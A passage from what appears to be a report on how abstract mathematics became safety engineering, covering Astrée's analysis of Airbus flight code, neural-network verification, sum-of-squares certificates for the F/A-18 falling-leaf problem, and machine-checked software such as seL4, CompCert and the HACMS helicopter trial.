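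$$\alpha(S)\sqsubseteq d \quad\text{exactly when}\quad S\subseteq\gamma(d),$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "at least as precise as".

The analyser then runs the program on descriptions, using a version of each instruction that may include extra states but never leaves out a possible one. It does this until it finds a description $d$ that another pass doesn't enlarge, which means that $F(\gamma(d))\subseteq\gamma(d)$. By Tarski's theorem, every reachable state then fits $d$, so the program cannot produce an error that $d$ excludes.

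### A loop that counts to 100

Consider a program that sets `i = 0` and then repeats `i = i + 1` while `i < 100`. At the head of the loop, where the program tests `i`, the value is either 0 or one more than an earlier value below 100. Its interval $X$ should therefore satisfy

$$X=[0,0]\sqcup\big((X\cap(-\infty,99])+1\big),$$

where $\sqcup$ is the least upper bound. Starting from the empty interval, repeated passes give [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, reaching [0, 100] after 101 passes. This is slow, and for a loop with no limit it would never finish.

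*Widening* speeds it up by replacing any bound that is still changing with infinity. After [0, 0] and [0, 1], the description becomes [0, ∞). Another pass produces [0, 100], which lies inside [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) is a safe description. *Narrowing* then replaces the infinite bound with the 100 from that pass. One more pass gives [0, 100] again, so the analyser can stop. The program leaves the loop only when `i` is at least 100, so the description at the exit is [100, 100].

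The analyser has proved in a few passes that `i` ends at exactly 100. If the program next used `i` to look up a cell in an array numbered 0 to 99, the analyser would correctly report an error.

### How coarseness causes false alarms

*The Astrée Static Analyzer*, from École Normale Supérieure, gives an example of a false alarm caused by a coarse description. A program records in a variable `B` whether `X` is zero, and later divides by `X` only if `B` is false, so the division is safe. But a description with a separate range for each variable doesn't record the link between `B` and `X`, so zero is still in the range of `X` at the division and the analyser raises an alarm.

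Engineers have to investigate every alarm because false alarms look the same as real errors in the list. The École Normale Supérieure page gives a typical false-alarm rate of 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations for general-purpose analysers. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 such operations. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues estimate in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003) that, at a 5% rate, checking the alarms by hand would take several person-years for a program of a few hundred thousand lines.

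### Astrée and the Airbus programs

Patrick Cousot argued that developers could avoid most false alarms by specialising an analyser for one class of programs. In the lecture *ASTRÉE*, Mauborgne recalls that this claim led to the Astrée project, which began in late 2001 out of a European project that included Airbus. The team started with 10,000 lines of avionics code, then analysed a full program. That program had run for ten years without a run-time error, so in principle every alarm was false and came from a weakness in the analyser.

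| Program | Lines of C | Time for one run | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program studied by Blanchet and colleagues, 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 1,200 at first, then 11 (3 on some versions) |
| Airbus A340 flight control, November 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | None |
| Airbus control program, 2007 | About 200,000 | About 6 h | 467 at first, then none |
| Airbus A380 flight control | About 1,000,000 | 14 h | No false alarms |

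The 2007 results are the most useful evidence of adoption because Airbus engineers did the work. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, explain how they got rid of the 467 alarms. Many came from a routine that appeared repeatedly in the program. In one place, its input ranged from about −5,000 to 6,700, but widening made the computed output about 200 times wider. Passing that output through the routine again expanded the range to the largest the computer could represent. The Astrée team added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms.

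Many of those came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. The entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée analysed all positions in the table together and could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers inserted an instruction to analyse each position separately, which reduced the total to 11.

At least one of the 11 alarms pointed to a real problem. The program checked that two hardware readings were large enough and then divided by their sum. But hardware can change such readings at any moment, so both could fall to zero between the check and the division. Delmas and Souyris say they reduced the number of alarms to zero but don't explain how they dealt with this one.

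### Fitting the tool to one family of programs

The Airbus programs are unusually easy to analyse in some ways. Software generates most of the code from engineers' block diagrams. Each program repeats one cycle of reading the sensors, computing and sending commands, and it never requests extra memory while running. On the other hand, the programs do a great deal of arithmetic with rounding errors and use thousands of true-or-false variables. The team added a new kind of description for each feature that caused many false alarms:

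- **Clocks.** Engineers supply the maximum number of cycles in a flight, so Astrée can show that a counter which rises at most once per cycle won't overflow. Delmas and Souyris used 3.6 million cycles, which is ten hours at 10 milliseconds each.
- **Decision trees.** These keep separate ranges for a number depending on whether a related variable is true or false, which removes the false alarm about `B` and `X`.
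- **Octagons.** These limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables. Applying them to every pair would be too expensive, so Astrée formed 2,600 small groups, of which only 400 improved the result. Reusing the list of helpful groups cut the 1 h 40 min run to 40 minutes.
- **Ellipsoids.** These handle digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining new readings with earlier outputs.

Filters show why intervals are sometimes hopeless. In one of the École Normale Supérieure examples, each output is

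$$s_n = 1.5\,s_{n-1} - 0.7\,s_{n-2} + \text{terms from the input}.$$

If an analyser uses only the fact that the last two outputs lie between $-M$ and $M$, it must allow for a value of $2.2M$ before adding the input. The bound keeps growing until the analyser reports an overflow. The filter is actually stable because of how successive outputs are related. An ellipse around the pair $(s_{n-1},s_n)$ captures this relation, because the filter maps a large enough ellipse into itself. Astrée calculates that the output stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

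The specialisation doesn't carry over easily to other kinds of software. A later version, AstréeA, was designed for avionics programs that run several tasks at once. According to *INS*, a project summary from the French research agency ANR, it could analyse a 1.6-million-line program after four years of work, but it still raised many alarms. Delmas and Souyris conclude that a dedicated tool requires a "one-to-one customer-supplier relationship", since a change to the program may require a change to the analyser.

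### What the proof leaves out, and its role in certification

Astrée proves that a program never performs an illegal operation, such as dividing by zero, overflowing or reading outside an array. It doesn't prove that the program flies the aircraft correctly, so a program that always commanded full left rudder could pass. Blanchet and colleagues also leave the program's running time to a separate analysis. Full proofs of correctness take other methods and far more human effort.

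The proof also assumes that each sensor input stays within the range engineers declare for it. Delmas and Souyris had to rewrite or remove some low-level functions that Astrée couldn't read. Astrée analyses the C code, so a faulty compiler could still introduce an error.

Airbus wanted such proofs because testing was becoming too expensive and could never cover every execution. But *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas) describes a development process that complies with the standard DO-178B as still the accepted sign of good avionics software. Neither Airbus paper describes a regulator accepting an Astrée proof in place of tests. The standard's successor, DO-178C, gained a supplement on formal methods in 2011, so applicants now have a recognised way to ask for that substitution.

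Airbus began using Astrée operationally at the end of 2004, shortly before the A380's first flight, according to the École Normale Supérieure page. AbsInt has sold the tool since 2009. AbsInt's undated list of users includes Airbus, a car-parts supplier and the European Space Agency, which used it on software that docked a cargo ship with the International Space Station in 2008. Cousot (2007) expected Airbus to build static analysis into software production for the A350. No independent account of Airbus using Astrée in 2025 or 2026 was found, so the evidence for current use is mainly AbsInt's own claims.

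### Neural networks

Neural networks are convenient to analyse by abstract interpretation because they are usually programs without loops. Each layer multiplies and adds numbers, then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) describes AI², an early abstract interpretation tool for neural networks that Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2018.

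AI² used *zonotopes*, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) recommends as a good compromise between speed and precision. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If $x=\varepsilon$, then $x-x$ is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic would give [−2, 2]. But ReLU has a kink at zero, and a zonotope has to enclose it. The usual enclosure of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon)$ is

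$$0.25+0.5\,\varepsilon+0.25\,\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is a new unknown. This ranges from −0.5 to 1, although the true output is never negative. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. An analyser can reduce them by splitting the problem at each kink, but the number of cases may double with every split.

The most common property is *robustness*, meaning that no small change to an input, such as slightly brightening or darkening each pixel, alters the network's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner settled 3,164 of them, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. It uses a close relative of abstract interpretation that bounds each layer with linear functions. PyRAT, which its developers describe as an abstract-interpretation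 tool, came third with 2,679.

The tool in second place, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, which is encouraging because specialisation has been the laborious part of the method. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) goes further by having language models write the abstract operations and accepting only those that pass a soundness check.

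The largest network in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions classifies images and has 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Most of the other networks are far smaller. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes image transformers cut down to two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. The aviation problems include 45 networks of 300 neurons each that recommend turns for aircraft to avoid collisions, and networks from Collins Aerospace that predict when parts will wear out.

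Guarantees can also reduce accuracy. One image network in the 2026 competition, which its developers trained specifically to be verifiable, classifies 57% of test images correctly. The winning tool could certify only 35% as both correct and robust.

Language models are harder still to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. For 40% of samples, it certified that tiny changes to the numbers representing the text would not change the predicted next word fragment. The method multiplies its error bounds by a safety factor chosen by experiment, so this is not a strict proof. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses verifiers on language models one layer at a time because the tools "do not scale yet to the full model".

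*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 fragments, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten fragments. An abstract description can cover many texts at once, but only if someone can find a simple description of the texts that matter. A small range of values around one sentence's numerical representation may contain few other real sentences and miss most of its paraphrases.

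A language model also lacks the ready-made specification that flight software has. The rules of the C language define which operations are illegal, so Blanchet and colleagues didn't have to write their own specification. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer. Robustness is easy to define, but a model that gives the same harmful answer to every version of a question is still robust.

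### Was this an import?

Abstract interpretation was about programs from the start. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces its origin to a 1973 summer school where Radhia Cousot saw Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct. This report's definition of an import covers the older mathematics of lattices and fixed points, but not abstract interpretation, the theory that made that mathematics useful to engineers.

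Astrée also uses less of the older mathematics than its theory might suggest. Some descriptions have no Galois connection, because some sets have no best description. For example, a disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, because any enclosing polygon can be made smaller by trimming a corner. In these cases, Astrée's designers rely on the map $\gamma$ alone. The essential parts are the order, the rule of never leaving out a real state, and Tarski's guarantee about descriptions that stop growing. Pure mathematics made a real but modest contribution, and much of the credit belongs to the people who adapted the analyser to Airbus's code.

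Lattice theory therefore reached engineers through abstract interpretation, a theory built for their problem. It is at level 4 of the adoption scale, because Airbus engineers ran Astrée on their own programs and published the results. Level 5 is plausible, but neither Airbus paper documents it. Airbus's use in 2004 came 49 years after Tarski's paper and 27 years after the Cousots'. The true lags may be shorter, since companies were already selling analysers based on abstract interpretation when Astrée began.

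The neural-network version is at level 3. Companies have supplied realistic test problems, but the competition reports don't describe an operator using the proofs to decide whether to deploy a network.

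## Real algebraic geometry and certificates for control systems

Astrée bounds a digital filter by finding an ellipse that the filter maps into itself. Control engineers look for similar regions in the states of an aircraft or a robot, which change continuously according to differential equations. If the equations are polynomial, proving that the machine stays inside a region usually means proving that certain polynomials are never negative. Real algebraic geometers had a theory of such proofs decades before engineers could use it.

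### When a nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares

A sum of squares of polynomials can never be negative. In 1888 David Hilbert worked out when the reverse holds. Every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares if it has one variable, if it has degree two, or if it has two variables and degree four. All other combinations of variables and even degree have exceptions. The best known is Theodore Motzkin's polynomial

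$$M = x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 + 1 - 3x^2y^2.$$

The Motzkin polynomial, $M = x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 + 1 - 3x^2y^2$, is never negative, because the average of the first three terms is at least their geometric mean, $x^2y^2$. But $M$ is not a sum of squares of polynomials. Any such polynomials could contain only the terms $1$, $xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$, so the coefficient of $x^2y^2$ in the sum of their squares would be a sum of squares of real numbers, which cannot be −3.

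Hilbert's seventeenth problem, posed in 1900, asks whether every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares of fractions of polynomials. Emil Artin proved in 1927 that it is. Motzkin's polynomial is not a sum of squares of polynomials, but it becomes one when multiplied by $x^2+y^2+1$.

Engineers usually need a polynomial to be nonnegative only where certain constraints hold. The *Positivstellensatz*, which Gilbert Stengle published in 1974, covers this case. It guarantees that if a list of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, one can derive an obvious contradiction by multiplying and adding the constraints and sums of squares. For example, $x^2+2x+2$ equals $(x+1)^2+1$, so a real solution of $x^2+2x+2=0$ would make a square plus 1 equal to zero. In other cases, the derivation may be extremely long.

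### Turning the search into a semidefinite program

Alfred Tarski, whose fixed-point theorem supports Astrée, also showed that an algorithm can settle every question of this kind, but the running time of such algorithms grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. In the doctoral thesis *Structured Semidefinite Programs and Semialgebraic Geometry Methods in Robustness and Optimization*, Parrilo (2000) searched only for sums of squares, which a computer can find much faster.

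The method writes a polynomial as $z^{\top}Qz$, where $z$ is a list of simpler terms and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. If $Q$ is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that $v^{\top}Qv\ge 0$ for every vector $v$, then factoring $Q$ gives a sum of squares. Parrilo's first example is

$$F = 2x^4+2x^3y-x^2y^2+5y^4.$$

With $z=(x^2,\,y^2,\,xy)$, every value of $\lambda$ gives a correct matrix:

$$F = z^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}2&-\lambda&1\\-\lambda&5&0\\1&0&2\lambda-1\end{pmatrix}z.$$

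The choice of $\lambda$ makes no difference to $F$, because $x^2\cdot y^2$ and $(xy)^2$ are the same thing and the extra terms cancel. But it does matter for $Q$. At $\lambda=0$ the last diagonal entry is −1, so the matrix is not positive semidefinite. At $\lambda=3$ it is, and factoring it gives

$$F=\tfrac12\left[(2x^2+xy-3y^2)^2+(y^2+3xy)^2\right].$$

Any $\lambda$ from about 0.77 to 3 would also work. Larger problems have many such free numbers. Finding values that make the matrix positive semidefinite is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem that already had efficient solvers in 2000. Earlier mathematicians had written polynomials in this form, but Parrilo notes that they looked for $Q$ with slow decision methods.

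The search for a Positivstellensatz contradiction is also a semidefinite program once an engineer limits the contradiction's degree. If the search fails, the engineer can raise the limit and try again, but a failed search proves nothing about the original question.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Suppose a system moves according to $\dot x=f(x)$ and has a resting state at 0. In symbols, a Lyapunov function $V$ satisfies

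$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and }\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0 \ \text{ for } x\neq 0.$$

Finding a Lyapunov function $V$ used to depend on insight. With Parrilo's method, an engineer can write $V$ as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use a solver to find values that make both $V$ and its rate of decrease sums of squares.

A *barrier certificate* shows that a system starting in a given region never reaches an unsafe one. It is a function $B$ that is nonnegative on the starting region, negative on the unsafe region, and increasing along the system's motion wherever $B=0$. For the system to reach the unsafe region, $B$ would have to decrease through zero, which the last condition rules out.

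Here is an invented example that uses the polynomial $F$ from above:

$$\dot x = y-2x^3-2x^2y+xy^2,\qquad \dot y=-x-5y^3.$$

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe region is the disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Try $B=1-x^2-y^2$. On the starting region $B$ is at least 0.64. Along the motion its rate of change is

$$\dot B = 2F=(2x^2+xy-3y^2)^2+(y^2+3xy)^2.$$

The two squares are both zero only at the origin, so $B$ is increasing everywhere on the circle $B=0$. For the unsafe region, expanding the brackets confirms that

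$$-B = 2(x-1)^2+2(y-1)^2+2+\left[1-(x-2)^2-(y-2)^2\right].$$

The last bracket is nonnegative throughout the unsafe disc, so $B$ is at most −2 there. The system therefore never enters the disc. The proof covers every starting point at once, and checking it takes only school algebra, without solving the differential equations.

### The F/A-18 and the falling leaf

The US Navy's F/A-18 Hornet was prone to a loss of control that pilots call the falling leaf. The aircraft rolls and yaws violently back and forth and typically drops 12,000 feet before it recovers, if it recovers at all. In a master's thesis on flight tests of the aircraft's upgraded software, the Navy test pilot Mitchell (2004) counts 18 Hornets that crashed this way.

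The Navy and Boeing eventually changed the control law, the rule by which the flight computer moves the control surfaces. The main addition was feedback from *sideslip* and its rate of change. Sideslip is the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011) compared the original and revised laws in two companion papers, both titled *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode*.

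The first paper uses the industry's standard linear analysis, which approximates the aircraft's motion near steady flight. Engineers calculate how far the strength or timing of each control signal can drift before the aircraft becomes unstable. Chakraborty and colleagues found that these margins were nearly the same for the two laws, and that both comfortably met the usual requirements. The revised law did better under a more advanced linear method when the analysis allowed for errors that couple the controls together. But no linear model can reproduce the falling leaf. A stable linear system recovers from every disturbance, however large, so linear analysis cannot show how large a disturbance the real aircraft can recover from.

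The second paper estimates this *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the aircraft returns to steady flight. Chakraborty and colleagues looked for the largest ellipsoid inside it. An ellipsoid of size 1 reaches 10° of sideslip and 25° of angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and the reach grows with the square root of the size. A Lyapunov function that decreases throughout a region containing an ellipsoid gives a lower bound on the largest size. Simulations give an upper bound, because a single start that ends in loss of control rules out every ellipsoid large enough to contain it.

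| How they found the bound | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed, with a Lyapunov function from the linear model | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Guaranteed, with a degree-2 function from sums of squares | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Guaranteed, with a degree-4 function from sums of squares | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Ceiling, from 2 million simulations of each law | 2.298 | 5.895 |

The revised law's guaranteed size is well above the original law's upper limit, so the revised law is better in this model. Its guaranteed ellipsoid reaches 21° of sideslip, compared with 14° for the original, and has about 14 times the volume. Simulation alone would also have ranked the revised law higher, but it could not have ruled out an unstable starting point closer to steady flight.

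The guarantee applies to a simplified model in one banked turn. The model has seven variables and cubic equations, and it leaves out the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. In simulations of a fuller model with those limits, the nearest unstable start for the original control law was at size 2.154, slightly outside the guaranteed 2.006.

The method played no part in the redesign and was used only afterwards to explain it. According to Mitchell, the manufacturer recommended feedback from sideslip and sideslip rate in 1990, ten years before Parrilo's thesis. Pilots feared that the change would make the aircraft less agile, and in 1993 the Navy withheld its support and concentrated on a new version, the Super Hornet. In May 2000, the month Parrilo defended his thesis, Hanley, Dunaway and Lawson presented a paper on the Super Hornet's flight controls that described its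 sideslip-rate feedback. The Navy flight-tested the upgrade for older Hornets in 2002 and 2003. Chakraborty and colleagues first presented their analysis in 2009, in *Applications of Linear and Nonlinear Robustness Analysis Techniques*.

An earlier analysis might not have prevented the crashes. Engineers often blame the failure to foresee the falling leaf on poor models of the airflow, and a certificate computed from a poor model would have had the same flaw. The upgrade team also had to estimate the angle of attack and the sideslip angle from other measurements, a problem the analysis doesn't address. Older Hornets had no sideslip sensor, and their angle-of-attack sensors worked only up to 35°, while the falling leaf reaches about 70°.

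### The cost of more variables

To certify a polynomial of degree four in $n$ variables, the list $z$ generally needs every term of degree two or less. There is one constant, $n$ single variables and $n(n+1)/2$ products, so $Q$ has side

$$1+n+\frac{n(n+1)}{2}=\frac{(n+2)(n+1)}{2}.$$

For $n=10$ the matrix has side 66. For $n=100$ it has side 5,151 and more than 13 million distinct entries. Higher degrees require larger matrices. The rate of decrease in the F/A-18 study has degree six in seven variables, which can require a matrix of side 120. Computing the degree-4 functions took seven to eight hours for each control law, compared with about seven minutes for degree 2. Chakraborty and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly seven to ten variables.

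One way to cut the cost is to accept only matrices that are easy to recognise as positive semidefinite. For example, a symmetric matrix qualifies if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A solver can impose this rule with linear programming, which handles much larger problems. Parrilo's example passes at $\lambda=1$, which gives

$$F=(x^2-y^2)^2+(x^2+xy)^2+4y^4.$$

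But it only just passes. If the coefficient of $x^4$ falls from 2 to 1.9, no $\lambda$ satisfies the rule, although a sum of squares still exists. Some methods then rewrite the problem using a different list $z$ and try again.

*Neural Sum-of-Squares* (Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues, 2025) shortens the list of terms itself, using a neural network trained on more than 100 million polynomials to predict which terms a sum of squares will need. For $4x^4+12x^2y^2+9y^4+1$, the standard list has six terms, but three are enough. If the predicted list is too short, the program adds terms until it finds a sum of squares or has tried the whole list, so a bad prediction slows the program but doesn't produce a false certificate. Pelleriti and colleagues report that they sped up the search by more than 100 times and solved problems with up to 100 variables. The speed-up depends on a short list being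 enough, which is not true of every polynomial.

### Learned certificates

A neural network can also serve as the barrier certificate. Networks can represent more complicated shapes than low-degree polynomials, but training tests the conditions only at sample points, so someone still has to verify that they hold everywhere. The usual derivative condition is undefined at the kinks in a ReLU network, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) replaces it with one that works there.

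In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes an ordinary formula instead. Solvers for logical and arithmetic formulas then try to prove each condition, and any condition they can't settle goes to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. One of the paper's examples has the same $B$, starting region and unsafe region as the invented example above, but its equations contain a cosine. The only suitable solver ran out of time on the last condition, so the language model wrote a Lean proof, which passed on the third attempt.

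The system produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 test problems (77%), compared with 60% for a single proposal without feedback. Using Lean avoids a weakness of sum-of-squares software, which calculates with rounded numbers and may return an identity that is only approximately true. The test problems are mathematical models, and only 25 have five or more variables, so this work is at level 2 of the adoption scale.

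### Who uses sums of squares

The older sum-of-squares method narrowly reaches level 4, because engineers outside the original group have used it to study their own controllers. *Region of attraction analysis for adaptive control of wing rock system* (Li, Ignatyev and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a controller that suppresses wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation. The method probably spread because control engineers already relied on Lyapunov functions and semidefinite programs, so they could use it without learning much algebraic geometry.

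These users are researchers, and their papers don't show whether any aircraft manufacturer has adopted the method. Level 5 was even further away in 2011, when Chakraborty and colleagues wrote that certification typically involved no nonlinear analysis.

The lag depends on which use counts as first. The F/A-18 study appeared 35 years after the Positivstellensatz (1974) and nine years after Parrilo's thesis. But the study was not fully independent, because Seiler had worked with Parrilo on SOSTOOLS, a free software package for sums of squares. The wing-rock paper appeared 47 years after the Positivstellensatz, though earlier independent uses may exist.

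## Type theory, separation logic and machine-checked software

Barrier certificates apply to a mathematical model of a controller, and Astrée only rules out illegal operations in the controller's code. To prove that a program does everything its designers specified, engineers need a logic that can express any property of the program and a way to check proofs too long for anyone to read, and both came from work on the foundations of mathematics.

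### From a paradox to proof assistants

In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. This set contains itself only if it doesn't, and vice versa. Russell published his remedy, *type theory*, in 1908. Every object has a type, and a set always has a higher type than its members, so nobody can write down a set that contains itself. Alonzo Church published a simpler version in 1940.

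Logicians later found that a statement can itself be a type, with its proofs as the objects of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is then a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair $(a,b)$, so the program

$$\text{swap}(a,b)=(b,a)$$

proves that "A and B" implies "B and A". Checking a proof then means checking that a program has the right type, which is a mechanical task.

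A *proof assistant* is software for writing machine-checked proofs. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) treat proofs as programs, while Isabelle/HOL is based on Church's version of type theory. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two landmarks from 2005, both in Rocq: Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, in about 60,000 lines, and CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C.

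### Two pointers that do not interfere

A *pointer* is a variable that holds the address of a memory cell. Suppose the cells at addresses $x$ and $y$ both hold 0, and a program writes 7 into the cell at $x$. The cell at $y$ still holds 0 only if $x$ and $y$ are different addresses. A proof in ordinary logic has to show that no two pointers hold the same address, and 100 pointers make 4,950 pairs.

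John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed *separation logic* around 2000 to avoid this. In their notation, $x\mapsto 0$ describes a memory with one cell, at address $x$, holding 0. The formula $P * Q$ means that the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying $P$ and the other $Q$. $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ means that if $P$ holds before the command $C$ runs, $C$ causes no memory error and $Q$ holds when it finishes.

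The proof that the write leaves $y$ alone starts from the rule for writing to a cell:

$$\{x\mapsto 0\}\;[x]:=7\;\{x\mapsto 7\}.$$

The *frame rule* allows anyone who has proved $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ to conclude $\{P*R\}\,C\,\{Q*R\}$, so long as $C$ doesn't reassign a variable that appears in $R$. Taking $y\mapsto 0$ as $R$ gives

$$\{x\mapsto 0 \,*\, y\mapsto 0\}\;[x]:=7\;\{x\mapsto 7 \,*\, y\mapsto 0\}.$$

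In separation logic, the starting condition places the cells at addresses $x$ and $y$ in parts of memory that do not overlap, so $x$ and $y$ cannot be the same address. The frame rule lets engineers verify one function at a time and ignore the rest of memory. Facebook's bug-finding tool Infer relies on this. The two best-known proofs about software, for seL4 and CompCert, mostly describe memory in other ways.

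### The seL4 microkernel

A *microkernel* is the core of an operating system, the part that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. If it works, an attacker who takes over one program cannot reach the others.

The seL4 microkernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The original proof covered 7,500 of those lines of C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project, including design and new research, took about 25 person-years. That is roughly 300 verified lines per person-year, or just over one per working day. Later projects brought the cost of verified high-assurance software to about $200 to $400 a line.

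The team wrote an abstract specification of what the microkernel must do and proved that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. This is much stronger than proving the absence of crashes, as Astrée does. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds proofs that the binary code correctly implements the C and that the microkernel enforces its access rules.

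The original paper, *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The later proof about the binary removed the compiler from that list. Trustworthy Systems also warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't capture. The hardware assumption can matter because the Spectre attacks of 2018 extract secrets by measuring how long a processor's operations take, and the seL4 proofs don't model time at that level.

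The proofs also need upkeep. seL4's *Fact Sheet* puts them at 1.3 million lines and reports no violation of a verified property since 2009. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, finished the basic correctness proof for 64-bit ARM processors in 2024 and, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the confidentiality proof in August 2026.

### CompCert and the random tests

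CompCert, a compiler built by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, addresses the risk of compiler errors, which Astrée does not cover. It comes with a proof that the compiled code behaves as the source program does. The proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They fed each program to several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

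Yang and colleagues also found bugs in CompCert, but these were outside the proof. Some came from an early stage of the compiler that Leroy's team had not verified. Others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time on testing, Yang and colleagues could find no more wrong-code bugs in CompCert. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no bugs in the optimising stages.

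This is unusually good evidence that abstract mathematics became usable safety engineering, because people with no stake in the proof attacked the product and its competitors in the same way, and the verified part withstood the attacks.

### The helicopter trial

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) paid professional hackers to attack verified software. Ammann cites it as the military precedent for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The researchers developed their methods on a hobbyist quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can also carry pilots.

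Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* says that the attackers had all the relevant documentation and source code, and that they assessed the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how they took control of the unprotected quadcopter. They got into the camera's computer over Wi-Fi, reached the encryption keys through a flaw in memory protection, overwrote them, and replaced the ground station with their own.

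The defenders rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines and moved the camera software into a partition of its own, away from flight control. They then did the same kind of work on the helicopter, using seL4 to keep the partitions apart. DARPA's *HACMS* reports these results for the helicopter:

| Stage | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Access to the unprotected system | Control of the flight computer |
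| Verified software, first round | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Verified software, second round | A foothold in the camera partition | No escape from the partition |
| In flight, two test pilots aboard | The same kind of foothold | No escape, and the pilots noticed no difference |

The attackers could still do damage inside a partition. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* describes an attack in which rogue camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

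The trial does not show how much of the added security came from proof. The defenders changed the architecture and verified the code at the same time, and DARPA describes no helicopter with the same partitions and unverified software. Partitions alone would have stopped some attacks. But they are only as strong as the microkernel that enforces them, and the proof provides assurance about the microkernel that six weeks of failed attacks cannot.

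### Reliance outside the laboratory

Type theory is the only one of the seven cases to reach level 5 of the adoption scale. The best evidence is *CompCert*, a 2018 paper by Kästner, Barrho and colleagues. It describes how the engine maker MTU used the CompCert compiler's proof to gain certification credit for safety-critical software under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear power plants. The decision to let hackers attack a helicopter with two people aboard also relied on proof, but the programme's own members made that decision.

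Evidence for seL4 alone is weaker. Collins Aerospace (2025) showed its autonomy software running on the microkernel in a laboratory rig. But the company had led a HACMS team when it was Rockwell Collins, so this use of seL4 is not fully independent.

The lag between the mathematics and its use depends on the starting point chosen. By about 2000, Intel was checking floating-point arithmetic in a version of Church's logic, about 60 years after Church's paper. Rocq grew out of a logic that dates from 1988, 30 years before the nuclear paper. Separation logic, like abstract interpretation, was about programs from the start, so it doesn't count as an import from abstract mathematics.

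### Two old objections

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program proofs would never earn the trust that mathematical proofs do. They said that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for program proofs because they are long and dull.

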